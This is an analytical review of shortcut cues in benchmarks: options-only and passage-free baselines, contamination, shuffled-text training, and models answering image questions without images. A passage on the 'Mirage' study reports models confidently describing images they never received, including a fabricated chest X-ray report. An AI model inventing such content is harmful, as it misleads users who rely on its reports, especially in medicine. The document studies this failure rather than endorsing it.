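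MMLU consists of exam questions in 57 subjects, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of it. SuperGPQA covers graduate-level knowledge, and MMMU-Pro has questions about images. GoldenSwag is the subset of HellaSwag left after other researchers tried to remove flawed items. Because chance differs widely between these tests, the last column shows how much of the gap between chance and 100% each score covers.

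| Benchmark | Chance (%) | Options-only accuracy (%) | Share of the distance from chance to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25 | 39 | 19% |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34 | 27% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10 | 51 | 46% |
| TruthfulQA, two options | 50 | 83 | 66% |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 87 | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25 | 93 | 91% |

On MMMU-Pro, the model picked the correct answer from ten options about half the time without seeing the image or the question. The GoldenSwag score is also higher than the HellaSwag score, although GoldenSwag was meant to be the cleaner set. Its creators had checked it by prompting models with the options, but training on the options can reveal cues that prompting misses. For example, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when prompted and 41% after fine-tuning.

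DeBERTa, a much smaller relative of BERT, reached similar accuracy on TruthfulQA, MMLU and HellaSwag, so the result doesn't depend on one model. But DeBERTa learned nothing from the ten-option benchmarks.

Chandak and colleagues treat their scores as a lower bound on the share of questions that a model can solve without seeing the question, since a better classifier might find more cues. The raw accuracies are too high to serve as that bound because they include lucky guesses. The 39% on MMLU includes many of these and is only 14 points above chance.

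Random splitting may also have helped the classifier. The paper prints the same chemistry question, with the same ten options, under two different ID numbers and subjects. This could be a mistake in the paper. But if MMLU-Pro contains the question twice, a random split could put one copy in the training half and the other in the test half, letting the classifier answer from memory. Counting such duplicates would show how much this matters.

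The comparison between MMLU and MMLU-Pro suggests that distractors written by models make the problem worse. MMLU-Pro added distractors written by GPT-4 Turbo, which raised the number of options from four to ten. Chance fell from 25% to 10%, but options-only accuracy rose slightly, from 39% to 41%. The classifier would score about this well if it recognised nearly all the added distractors and then did as well on the remaining four options as it does on MMLU. The two benchmarks also differ in their questions, so the comparison is suggestive at best. The classifier scored 61% on a version of MMLU for which a language model wrote the questions and all the options.

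Other evidence on model-written distractors is mixed. In *BenchMarker*, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) had language models check benchmark items against rules that educators use. The models found implausible distractors in 17% of MMLU-Pro items and 7% of MMLU items. Ovcharov had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write new distractors for 113 of the judges' exam questions. Without seeing the question, the same model then picked the correct option 38.1% of the time, compared with 27.4% with the original distractors, but with so few items the difference could be due to chance. Zotos and colleagues found that distractors from language models were often about as prevalent in Wikipedia as those from experts, so prevalence probably doesn't explain the MMLU-Pro result.

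### Reasoning models without the question

Unlike the classifiers, models that write out their reasoning before answering leave a record of how they choose. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, used this to study what models do when they have only the options. They tested twelve language models, with and without reasoning, on 1,000 questions each from MMLU, SuperGPQA and ARC, a set of school science questions. They gave the models no training on the benchmarks and no solved examples, and instructed them to use any strategy necessary.

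All twelve models scored well above chance (25%), and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the models had the question, but in only 15 when they did not, so it was not the main cause of these scores. With the options alone, reasoning raised GPT-5 Mini's score on ARC from 46.4% to 52.9% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's on MMLU from 46.5% to 45.3%. Longer reasoning added little more. When the researchers offered "I don't know" as a fifth option, most scores dropped by a few points at most and stayed far above 25%.

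To see which strategies the models used, one of the researchers read 180 reasoning traces on ARC items, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3 235B. The traces contained five:

- recalling facts about the options;
- eliminating options that are false in themselves, such as a food chain in which spiders eat grass;
- finding patterns, such as three non-renewable resources and one renewable one;
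- guessing the missing question and then answering it;
- relying on a shallow cue, such as 1.5 being the "messiest" number.

Only the last is unrelated to the skills a science test is meant to measure. On ARC, traces that used a shallow cue had about half the odds of ending in the correct answer compared with traces that did not. The same analysis on MMLU showed no clear effect.

Models often tried to guess the question, and they often succeeded. In ARC traces where the model guessed the question and reached the correct answer, the guess had the same meaning as the real question 83% of the time, compared with 9% when the answer was wrong. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%.

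In one trace, the model inferred the missing question from the options oil, coal, trees and aluminium. It identified trees as the only renewable resource and aluminium as the only metal, then reasoned about what a teacher would be likely to ask. It chose "Which of the following is a renewable resource?" and answered "trees".

It is hard to tell whether the model in this example inferred the question or used a shortcut. It first found the odd one out, then thought of a question that would make that option correct. When a cue leads a model to the right option, a question invented to fit that option will often resemble the real one. The 83% and 9% figures could therefore arise even if the guessed question had little effect on the choice. An experiment could test this by having the model write its question before choosing an option, then giving only that question and the options to a fresh copy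 of the model.

The traces may also be an unreliable record of what the model did. Among other checks, Balepur and colleagues found that GPT-5 could predict a model's answer from its trace more than 90% of the time, and that the traces mentioned planted cues, such as two identical options. They still treat the traces as soft evidence, which seems right, since a trace can be consistent with an answer without having caused it.

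Later models can do even more with options alone. On the judges' exam, Ovcharov first discarded every question that Claude Haiku 4.5 could usually answer from its options. GPT-5.6 still scored 51.5% on the 8,128 that remained, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3%. A preference for certain letters can inflate such scores, because the correct option was A in 29% of these questions. Ovcharov therefore calculated what each model's letter habits would earn by themselves:

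$$\text{habit} = \sum_{j} q_j g_j$$

Here $q_j$ is how often the model picks letter $j$, and $g_j$ is how often that letter is correct. Llama 3.1 8B answered A 92% of the time, and its letter preferences alone would give it 28.7%, which accounts for nearly all of its apparently better-than-chance score of 29.2%. GPT-5.6's letter preferences would give it 25.0%, so the remaining 26.5 points of its score came from the content of the options. Most of the other models in the study scored almost no higher than their letter preferences would give them.

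### Flaw or skill

Chandak and colleagues regard options-only success as a defect of multiple-choice testing. A model that separates correct options from wrong ones has not shown that it could produce the answer itself, and if it can tell them apart without seeing the question, its score is weak evidence that it can answer questions. Balepur and colleagues reply that students with partial knowledge also eliminate options and make inferences, and that working out a missing question can be harder than answering it. They argue that options-only accuracy alone cannot show that a benchmark is flawed.

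In *BenchMarker*, Balepur and colleagues have three language models answer each item from its options alone and guess the question. They count the item as having a shortcut only if the models answer correctly and the guessed question differs from the real one. On TruthfulQA, this criterion lowers the share of suspect items from 83% to 6%.

The 6% figure understates the problem, because the logistic regression in *Judging by the Cover* cannot infer a question and still gets 68.9% from negations, hedges and length. A model that guesses the question correctly could have solved the item by inference, but the item still contains cues that a model can learn. Questions are also easy to guess in TruthfulQA, where an answer such as "No, water cannot be turned into wine" practically contains its question.

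Part of the disagreement comes from the difference between training and prompting. A classifier trained on thousands of labelled sets of options can learn the habits of one dataset's writers, so its success is good evidence of artefacts. A model given no labelled examples must rely on what it has already learned about the subject and about how people write tests. Some of that is real knowledge. For example, in the question about children under 14, choosing "minor" over "various" requires knowledge of the Ukrainian civil code, whether or not the question is visible.

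Even so, an exam that a candidate can pass without reading the questions does not test whether the candidate can apply the law to them. Law exam questions can be written so that the options alone don't give away the answer. Ovcharov also tested GPT-5.6 on Swiss law exams in which every option, such as "i and iii", refers to numbered statements in the question. Without the questions, its accuracy was 22.8%.

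BERT, when trained on the answer options alone in 2019, scored each option separately, so it could not look for the odd one out or work out the question from the whole set. Any cues it used must have been within single options, such as length, wording or plausibility.

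## Training with the passage, the question or the image missing

Removing only the passage leaves the question, which can help a model choose among the options. In the 2019 experiment, training BERT on questions and options instead of options alone added about six points on both parts of RACE and four to six on the two versions of MCScript, but less than half a point on MC500 and DREAM.

A reader can answer some questions from general knowledge, without the passage. For example, most people can guess that someone washed their hair in the shower. When general knowledge isn't enough, one option may still be more plausible than the others. A model may also have seen the passage, or the test item itself, during pretraining.

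If the question is missing instead, the model can compare each option with the passage. Exam writers often make distractors by misstating the passage, so the one option that agrees with it is usually correct, whatever the question was. This may be why BERT did almost as well on DREAM after training without questions as after clean training. Span extraction has no options to compare, but questions tend to be about names, dates and main events, so a model can guess which words someone would ask about.

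### The 2018 baselines

Kaushik and Lipton measured both effects by assigning questions at random and by replacing passages. The passage-only models still had each passage's original answer as the label.

Besides SQuAD, they used four datasets. In the Children's Book Test (CBT), the passage is 20 consecutive sentences from a book, and the question is the next sentence with one word missing. The model chooses among ten words of the same part of speech. In the CNN dataset, the question is a summary sentence of a news article with a name missing, and all names are replaced with codes. In Who-did-What, the question is the opening sentence of one article with a person's name missing, and the passage is a second article about the same events. bAbI has 20 tasks with very simple stories generated from templates.

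They tested the gated attention reader and a weaker model, a memory network, which stores short pieces of the passage and looks up the relevant ones. For SQuAD they used QANet, then one of the best models. The table gives F1 for SQuAD and percent accuracy for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Model | Chance | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBT, names | Memory network | 10 | 35.0 | 29.1 | 24.1 |
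| CBT, names | Gated attention | 10 | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| CBT, common nouns | Memory network | 10 | 37.6 | 32.4 | 24.4 |
| CBT, common nouns | Gated attention | 10 | 70.7 | 54.0 | 36.7 |
| CBT, verbs | Memory network | 10 | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |
| CBT, prepositions | Memory network | 10 | 55.2 | 56.9 | 30.1 |
| CNN | Gated attention | about 4 | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
| Who-did-What | Gated attention | about 29 | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
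| SQuAD | QANet | – | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |

On verbs and prepositions, the question-only model beat the full model. The missing word in "She put the cup ___ the table" depends mostly on the sentence itself, so the story adds little. A model with the full input could ignore the story and match the question-only score, but the memory network evidently didn't learn to do that. It also did worse with the full input on one bAbI task, where it scored 39%, compared with 60% with random questions.

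A small drop in accuracy can mean that the model uses the passage poorly. On CBT names, the memory network lost 5.9 points when it had only the question, while the gated attention reader lost 24.3. Testing only the memory network would have suggested that the stories hardly matter.

Passage-only models exceeded 50% on 14 of the 20 bAbI tasks. Two of those 14 have yes-or-no answers, so 50% is chance, but on another the passage-only model scored 100%. On a task about whether one object fits inside another, the question-only model scored 91%, compared with 93% for the full input. The objects probably keep the same relative sizes from story to story, so a model can learn those sizes from the training labels.

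Kaushik and Lipton suspected that models also learned facts about particular people from the training items, which they saw as a good reason to replace names with codes, as the CNN dataset does. They judged SQuAD unusually well designed because its partial-input scores were so low, but those scores also depend on the model. QANet had little knowledge of the world and had to find the right words in a passage of gibberish. A model that has already learned the facts and can answer in its own words might do much better on the same questions.

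### Removing the question at test time

Sen and Saffari fine-tuned BERT on intact items from five span-extraction datasets and altered the questions only at test time, giving the model the first half of each question, the first word, or no question. The table shows the F1 scores.

| Dataset | No question | First word | First half | Full question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 49.5 | 22.8 | 36.4 | 75.6 |
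| TriviaQA | 30.4 | 31.8 | 45.8 | 58.7 |
| Natural Questions | 32.7 | 50.3 | 61.4 | 73.5 |
| QuAC | 20.2 | 22.4 | 25.2 | 33.3 |
| NewsQA | 13.4 | 26.3 | 43.6 | 60.1 |

On SQuAD 2.0, BERT scored more than twice as high with no question as with only the question's first word. Sen and Saffari attribute this mainly to the "impossible" questions, which make up about half of the SQuAD 2.0 test they used. The scoring gives full credit for abstaining on these questions, so a program that always abstains would score about 50. BERT would score about the same if it abstained whenever the question was blank, but given only "Who", it might name a person and lose the credit.

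The score of 49.5 is therefore not evidence that BERT can infer a missing question. The other four datasets also contain impossible questions, which may have raised their no-question scores too.

The first-word scores are more informative, because they show that much of what a question contributes on these datasets is the type of answer to look for. On Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches, BERT scored 50.3 from the first word of the question alone. Sen and Saffari wrote a simple program that answers "who" with the first person named in the passage, "when" with the first date, and so on. It scored 35.9 on Natural Questions and 30.0 on SQuAD 2.0. Always answering with the first person named, without using the question, scored 24.1 and 26.7.

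### Reading exams without the passage

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests*, ran the kind of test without passages that the 2019 experiment lacked. They used ELECTRA, which is about the size of BERT-large but better at reading comprehension, and trained it on RACE++, which extends RACE with college-level exams. They trained and tested one system with the passages and another without them.

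| Test | Chance | With passages | Without passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE++ | 25.0 | 86.8 | 59.1 |
| COSMOSQA | 25.0 | 73.2 | 52.8 |
| ReClor | 25.0 | 48.8 | 38.0 |
| DREAM | 33.3 | 86.0 | 46.1 |
| IBM-Debater | 50.0 | 65.0 | 50.0 |

Without passages, ELECTRA scored 59.1% on RACE++, keeping 55% of its above-chance accuracy. BERT, trained without passages but tested with them, scored lower on the two parts of RACE, at 48.1% and 51.5%. The questions and options in these exams therefore contain more than enough information to account for BERT's scores. But BERT was a weaker model and may have found less in the questions and options, so it may still have used the test passages.

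Raina and colleagues attribute the scores without the passage to world knowledge. In one of their examples, a question about a charity has the obvious answer "sick children". But the system also had the options, so it could use cues such as their length and wording. An options-only system would have shown how much those cues contributed. The results on other datasets partly support the knowledge explanation. The system had trained only on RACE++, yet it scored 52.8% on COSMOSQA, a commonsense test from a different source. Habits peculiar to the writers of Chinese school exams would help little there, although a general tendency to make correct answers longer could carry over.

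IBM-Debater is a useful control because its questions give no clue to the answer. Each asks whether a speech argues for or against a topic, and each topic has equal numbers of speeches on both sides. Without the speeches, the system scored exactly 50%.

Raina and colleagues also gave the normally trained system a growing share of each passage. On the text datasets, accuracy rose roughly in a straight line:

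$$A(t) \approx A_0 + t\,(A_1 - A_0)$$

Here $t$ is the share of the passage shown, $A_0$ is the accuracy with none of it and $A_1$ is the accuracy with all of it. We would expect such a straight line if each question depended on a single sentence and those sentences were spread evenly through the passages, because showing the first 30% of every passage would then reveal the needed sentence for 30% of the questions. So the line doesn't imply that the system gradually builds an understanding of each passage.

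DREAM's curve rose more slowly at first, which is consistent with most of its questions needing information from several sentences. Accuracy on the speeches rose sharply and then levelled off. It was 64.5% with only the first fifth of a speech, almost as high as with the whole speech, and 52.5% with only the last fifth. These figures are imprecise because there were only 200 speeches, but speakers do tend to announce their position early.

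Careful question writing can make the passage necessary. For *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Difficult?* (Sugawara, Nangia and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers wrote 4,340 multiple-choice questions on passages from seven sources, including RACE and MCTest. To qualify, the workers had to pass a test that the researchers graded partly on whether the wrong options would look correct to a careless reader. The instructions included questions answerable without the passage as examples of what to avoid.

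Sugawara and colleagues then removed passages, questions or both. The accuracy of DeBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, fell sharply, and training on these incomplete items did not improve it significantly. Faint cues could remain, because a few thousand items may be too few for a model to learn them. But the new questions on RACE passages showed no severe artefacts, which suggests that RACE's weakness comes from its questions and options.

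### Knowledge and contamination

A language model can also answer without a passage because of contamination, which means its pretraining data contained the test items or their source texts. *LASTINGBENCH* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) looked for this in question-answering tests with very long contexts. They gave nine language models the questions without the contexts and counted only answers that matched the reference exactly. GPT-4o got 41% right on HotpotQA, 35% on 2WikiMQA and 27% on MuSiQue. The lowest scores among the nine models were 26%, 23% and 7% on the same tests.

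These models had no options to choose from, so cues in distractors can't explain the scores. Guessing still helps on some questions, because HotpotQA and 2WikiMQA include comparisons such as which of two films came out first.

The three tests cover facts from Wikipedia, so a model can give a director's birthplace without having seen the test question. Contamination with source texts is nearly unavoidable here, since language models routinely train on Wikipedia. Fang and colleagues take a correct answer without context as a sign of leakage, but it is hard to tell whether the model learned the fact or memorised the test item. Only learning the fact would help with new questions on the same subject.

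Rewording the questions should help distinguish these cases, because a memorised answer may depend on the exact wording. Fang and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase the questions and gave the models the contexts again. On 2WikiMQA, Qwen3-8B fell from 83% to 50%, GPT-4o stayed at 72%, and Phi-4 rose from 63% to 80%. The fall for Qwen3-8B could reflect memorisation, but it is weak evidence, because if paraphrasing can raise a score by 17 points, it probably changes more than the model's access to a memorised answer.

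They also changed questions so that the original answer should no longer be correct. On HotpotQA, Claude 3 Haiku still gave the original answer to 40% of these questions, and GPT-4o to 18%. Memorisation could cause this, but so could ignoring part of the question. When Sen and Saffari negated the questions in Natural Questions, BERT's agreement with the original answers fell only from 73.5 to 68.9. BERT was given the passage and seemed to ignore the negation.

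A more direct method is to search the pretraining data. *NanoKnow* (2026) uses nanochat, a family of small language models with a known pretraining corpus, and divides questions from SQuAD and Natural Questions by whether the answer appears in that corpus. Without passages, the larger models answered more questions correctly, and all the models improved greatly when given a passage containing the answer. A model with enough knowledge can therefore answer some SQuAD questions without the passages, although QANet's F1 without them was 4.0 in 2018. Finding the answer in the corpus shows that the model could have learned the fact, but one would also have to find the question to show that it could have memorised the test item.

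People who build new tests can often ignore this distinction and remove any question that models answer without the text. For *RECON* (2026), a test of memory over long case files, three language models tried all 1,604 questions without the files. The filter removed the 190 questions (11.8%) that more than one model answered correctly. The models had instructions to abstain unless confident, which reduces lucky guesses but may keep questions that a model could answer if it abstained less often.

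### Visual questions without the image

Tests that combine images and text have the same problem, since models can answer many of the questions without the image. *MMGist* (2026) reports that language models without the images scored 66.7% on AI2D, which has questions about science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which has college-level questions about figures and pictures. It attributes such scores to world knowledge and to wording that gives away the answer.

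Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose a way to separate patterns in a test from prior knowledge. They divide a test into five parts, train a text-only model on the questions and answers in four, and test it on the fifth, repeating this until each part has been held out once. They then subtract the model's score from before training. Prior knowledge should contribute to both scores, so the difference mostly reflects what the model learned from the other test questions, plus any benefit from practice with the format.

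For Qwen2-7B, the difference was 17.9 points on VSI-Bench, which has questions about videos of rooms, and 13.1 points on CV-Bench. Both benchmarks use questions generated from templates. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer "2", and in CV-Bench's questions about which object is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 questions that include them. On MMMU, the score fell by 0.7 points. GPT-4o still answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without images, so it probably relied on knowledge.

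Brown and colleagues also fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 intact questions made with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points when tested with the videos and by 18.8 points when tested without them. Even though every training item included a video, most of the improvement may have come from learning which answers were common.

Models do not always point out that an image is missing. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked models 200 questions about images without attaching any. The models confidently described the absent images more than 60% of the time on average. For example, GPT-5 wrote a report on a chest X-ray that it had never received and found nothing abnormal. Asadi and colleagues call such a description a mirage. They define a model's mirage score on a benchmark as

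$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}} \times 100\%$$

Four leading models of 2025 had average mirage scores of about 70–80% across six benchmarks. Unlike the retained share, the mirage score does not correct for guessing. The table shows the effect on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 five-option medical questions. The last column subtracts the expected guessing accuracy of 20% from both accuracies.

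| Model | Without images (%) | With images (%) | Mirage score | Ratio above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 67% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 75% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 49% | 31% |

In these results, Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.9% without images and gained 39.9 points from having them, which also conflicts with the paper's statement that every model scored more without images than it gained from them. All three models still scored far above chance without images.

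The wording of the prompt affects such scores. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. They infer that the model can use hidden patterns when it answers as though an image were present, but not when it is told to guess. The instruction to guess might also have made its reasoning less thorough. Either way, filtering with prompts that mention the missing evidence can leave guessable questions in place.

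Without images, Gemini 3 Pro was more accurate when the prompt named the benchmark. The model may have seen test items, or it may have learned from published training items what answers to expect. Asadi and colleagues consider both likely.

### The super-guesser

To see how well a model could do from text alone, Asadi and colleagues trained one they call the "super-guesser" on ReXVQA, a set of four-option questions about chest X-rays. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a text-only language model with about three billion parameters, on 100,000 of the 572,952 public training questions, without the X-rays. They then tested it, also without X-rays, on the public test set and a private one, each with about 41,000 questions.

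The super-guesser took first place on the benchmark and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. *ReXVQA* (Pal, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports the other models' scores. MedGemma, a medical model from Google that had access to the X-rays, scored highest of these with 83.24% on the private test, followed by Janus-Pro-7B with 66.56% and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 63.31%. First place would therefore require more than 83.24%, compared with 25% for chance.

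The comparison with radiologists is weaker than it sounds. Pal and colleagues gave 200 cases to three radiology residents, who are still in training. The residents scored 65.7%, 69.7% and 77.3%, an average of 70.9%, so the super-guesser beat the best resident by less than it beat the average. The residents also had no chance to learn the question writer's habits from 100,000 examples, and neither did the eight models that Pal and colleagues tested, which all predate the dataset's release. A vision-language model fine-tuned on the same questions with the X-rays would have been a fairer competitor.

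The model is unlikely to have memorised the test items, because Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before ReXVQA. It must have relied on general medical knowledge and on patterns it learned from the training questions. Several features of the dataset could have produced such patterns.

GPT-4o wrote all the questions and options from radiologists' reports, without seeing the X-rays. Because it worked from similar prompts each time, it is likely to have phrased correct and incorrect options in consistently different ways, and a model trained on 100,000 examples can learn those differences. The test questions were produced the same way, so they would contain the same differences.

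Medical base rates could also help. About 36% of the questions ask which finding is present, and about 36% ask which is absent. Radiologists' reports often state that certain common problems are absent, so a model can learn which findings they usually rule out. The scores of models given the X-rays fit this explanation. Phi-3.5, a small general-purpose model, scored 79.5% on questions about absent findings and 36.4% on questions about present ones. MedGemma was far ahead of the other models on present findings but slightly behind two general-purpose models on absent ones. An early expert review also found questions with more than one valid answer, most often among those about absent findings, and Pal and colleagues revised their procedure to remove them.

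Asadi and colleagues did not measure how much each of these cues contributed. They could have separated prior knowledge from learned patterns by scoring the same Qwen model before fine-tuning, using the method of Brown and colleagues. They could also have trained another copy on the options alone to see whether the questions mattered.

The super-guesser is a partial-input baseline, since it processes only text and had no images in training or testing. To repeat the 2019 design, researchers would have to fine-tune a vision-language model without the X-rays and then test it with them. That model could also use what it had already learned about X-rays, so its score would be a weaker measure of the cues in the text.

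The result is strong evidence against ReXVQA as a test of whether a model can interpret X-rays, but it doesn't show that MedGemma ignores them. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on other data by keeping a yes-or-no question fixed and swapping the X-ray. A later version of MedGemma changed 53.5% of its correct answers when the correct answer for the new X-ray was the opposite, and 23.9% when it was the same. It was clearly using the images, though not reliably. Another medical model, LLaVA-Med, answered "yes" to every question.

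Lotfinia and colleagues also tested a text-only version of MedGemma. It scored 91.8% on a set of questions where the finding was always present, because it nearly always answered "yes". Across all questions about whether a finding was present, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on "yes" cases and on "no" cases) was 49.4%. A text-only model gets the same questions about patients with and without a finding, so it cannot beat chance on this measure. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two board-certified radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the AI systems scored between 50% and 73%.

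## Training on scrambled text

In the 2019 experiment, shuffling the training passages did less damage than removing them, because shuffling kept every word. How much BERT could have learned from them depends on what a text still conveys when its words are out of order.

### What shuffling destroys and what it keeps

A shuffled text has the same vocabulary, names and numbers as the original, so it shares just as many words with each question and answer option. A reader can usually still work out its topic. Shuffling removes the syntax, and with it the information about who did what to whom, or which part of a sentence a "not" applies to.

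Many questions can be answered without knowing the word order. For example, a passage might read, "Nora missed the last train, so her brother drove her to the airport in his van." The question asks how Nora got to the airport, and the options are "by van", "by bus", "by taxi" and "by bicycle". Only "van" appears in the passage, so a program that counts shared words gets the answer even if the passage is scrambled. If one of the options were "by train", it would tie with "by van", and the program would have to connect "missed" with "train".

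Other questions depend entirely on word order. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues, 2021) gives the pair "The hungry cat chased the scared mouse" and "The scared mouse chased the hungry cat". Both sentences contain the same words, so a model that sees them shuffled cannot tell them apart. If a test asks who did the chasing and contains both versions equally often, the best possible accuracy is 50%. But if the cat does the chasing in 90% of the items, a model that always answers "the cat" scores 90% without using word order.

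In ordinary English, the words in a sentence often indicate their order. *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?* (2024) gives the example of "Sam throws the rock", which makes sense in only one order, unlike "Sam beats John", which also makes sense with the names swapped. The paper reports that a model trained to reorder sentences could use such cues to restore the original order.

Whitammer and colleagues used a search program to put shuffled words back in order. The program starts from a random order, cuts it into pieces, rearranges them, and keeps the result if the language model GPT-2 assigns it a higher probability. On newspaper sentences, the reconstructions scored 50 on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences on which the original text scores 100. Shuffling lowered models' scores on nearly all the tasks in GLUE, a widely used collection of language tests, but the reconstructed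 sentences caused little or no loss on most of them. The search uses only the shuffled words and what GPT-2 had learned about English, so the shuffled words must have contained most of what those tasks require.

### Training and testing with and without word order

Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, tested all four combinations of intact and shuffled fine-tuning and test data. They pretrained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on ordinary text from books and Wikipedia, then fine-tuned it on each task with either intact or shuffled sentences. Each shuffled test used 100 random orders of every item.

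The three inference tasks are MNLI (short for MultiNLI) and RTE, in which the model judges whether one text follows from another, and QNLI, in which it judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. In MRPC and PAWS, it judges whether two sentences are paraphrases; in SST-2, whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative opinion; and in CoLA, whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. The table gives percent accuracy for every task except CoLA, where the score is a correlation multiplied by 100 and guessing scores 0. The last column gives the retained share for models trained on shuffled text and tested on unshuffled text.

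| Task | Intact training, intact test | Intact training, shuffled test | Shuffled training, intact test | Shuffled training, shuffled test | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 86.1 | 68.1 | 83.0 | 80.0 | 94% |
| QNLI | 92.5 | 81.1 | 89.3 | 87.5 | 93% |
| SST-2 | 93.8 | 80.8 | 89.1 | 86.1 | 89% |
| MRPC | 89.1 | 75.9 | 79.7 | 79.2 | 76% |
| PAWS | 94.5 | 62.2 | 72.0 | 65.2 | 50% |
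| RTE | 73.6 | 56.7 | 57.9 | 59.1 | 33% |
| CoLA | 52.4 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0% |

Training on shuffled text lowered scores on the intact test sets by only 3 to 5 points for MNLI, QNLI and SST-2, but by 16 points for RTE and 22 for PAWS. The CoLA score fell to zero. CoLA is a special case because shuffling an acceptable sentence nearly always makes it unacceptable, but its label stays "acceptable", so these examples become mislabeled as well as uninformative.

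PAWS contains many sentence pairs that differ by a word swap, such as "the flight from Oslo to Rome" and "the flight from Rome to Oslo". Shuffling the words in both sentences makes such a pair look just like a true paraphrase. The 72.0% on PAWS is very uncertain because the standard deviation across fine-tuning runs was 13.8 points. A RoBERTa with random starting weights scored 56.6% on PAWS and 70.3% on MRPC, so the retained shares for these two tasks, which assume a floor of 50%, are too high.

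The MNLI row also shows that test-time ablation can overstate the importance of word order. Shuffling the test text lowered the normally trained model's score by 18 points, but the model trained on shuffled text scored 12 points higher on the same shuffled test. Both models were tested on the same information, so about two-thirds of the loss came from the mismatch between training and test data. Sinha and colleagues call this effect domain matching. They report it for every task, although on CoLA both models scored close to zero and the one trained on shuffled text scored lower.

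After fine-tuning on shuffled text, RoBERTa scored 80.0% on the shuffled MNLI test and 83.0% on the intact one. It could learn almost nothing about English word order from the shuffled data, so it probably used what it had learned in pretraining. Sinha and colleagues pretrained a second RoBERTa on the same corpus with the words in each sentence shuffled, which makes it a good control. After fine-tuning on shuffled text, this model scored 79.8% on the shuffled MNLI test and 79.9% on the intact one. On SST-2, intact text raised the ordinary model's score by 3.0 points and the control's by 0.2. The gain therefore depended on pretraining on ordinary sentences.

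The same comparison shows that a low score after shuffled training doesn't always mean that a task requires word order. After fine-tuning on shuffled RTE items, the model pretrained on shuffled text scored 65.7% on the intact test, compared with 57.9% for the ordinary model. It also did better on MRPC and CoLA. Sinha and colleagues suggest that an ordinary model represents shuffled and intact sentences very differently, so what it learns from one kind transfers poorly to the other. If they are right, the 33% retained share understates how much a model can learn from shuffled RTE items, although RTE scores are imprecise because the test has only 277 items.

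Deleting words gives an even clearer example of a model scoring higher when the test text is intact. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) fine-tuned a RoBERTa model on MNLI after removing all the nouns. It scored 77.7% on a test without nouns and 85.8% on the intact test, compared with 87.8% after fine-tuning on unaltered data. Having nouns in the test raised the model's score by eight points even though the fine-tuning data contained almost none, so it must have learned to use them before fine-tuning.

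Si and colleagues tested their BERT models only on intact text, so the models' scores after training on shuffled text include any such gain. The size of that gain could be quite different for reading comprehension, where passages run to hundreds of words, than for GLUE, where most items are a sentence or two.

### Word matching and cues in the test items

Models also often answer shuffled items correctly without being trained on shuffled text. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) took GLUE items that fine-tuned models had answered correctly and shuffled the words of one sentence in each. On five two-choice tasks, between 76% and 89% of the answers stayed correct, where chance was 50%. On CoLA, accuracy fell to 51%.

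In one example, the model had to judge whether two questions from the website Quora were duplicates. It still answered "duplicate" after the words of one question were scrambled from "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" to "marijuana can cancer How you smoking give lung?" Pham and colleagues argue that a system that understood language would either reject such input or guess. This standard seems too strict, because most people would also recognise the scrambled question.

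The models' answers on their other test are harder to defend. They swapped two random nouns, which turned the same question into "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?" On the Quora data, 87% of the models' answers stayed the same. Some swaps don't change the meaning, and the researchers did not relabel the items, so the true error rate is unknown. But they also found attention heads (components that direct information from one word to another) that link matching words in the two sentences regardless of position. These heads would let a model judge similarity by matching words.

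Recent language models tolerate shuffled words less well than an older, fine-tuned model did. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis shuffled the words of MNLI items and tested six models on them, including Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The models kept 32–52% of their above-chance accuracy. By the same measure, the RoBERTa that Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned on intact MNLI kept 66%, probably because it had learned MNLI's cues from the training set, while the newer models only had a prompt. On ANLI, whose writers tried to fool strong models and so left fewer cues, the six models kept 2–26%.

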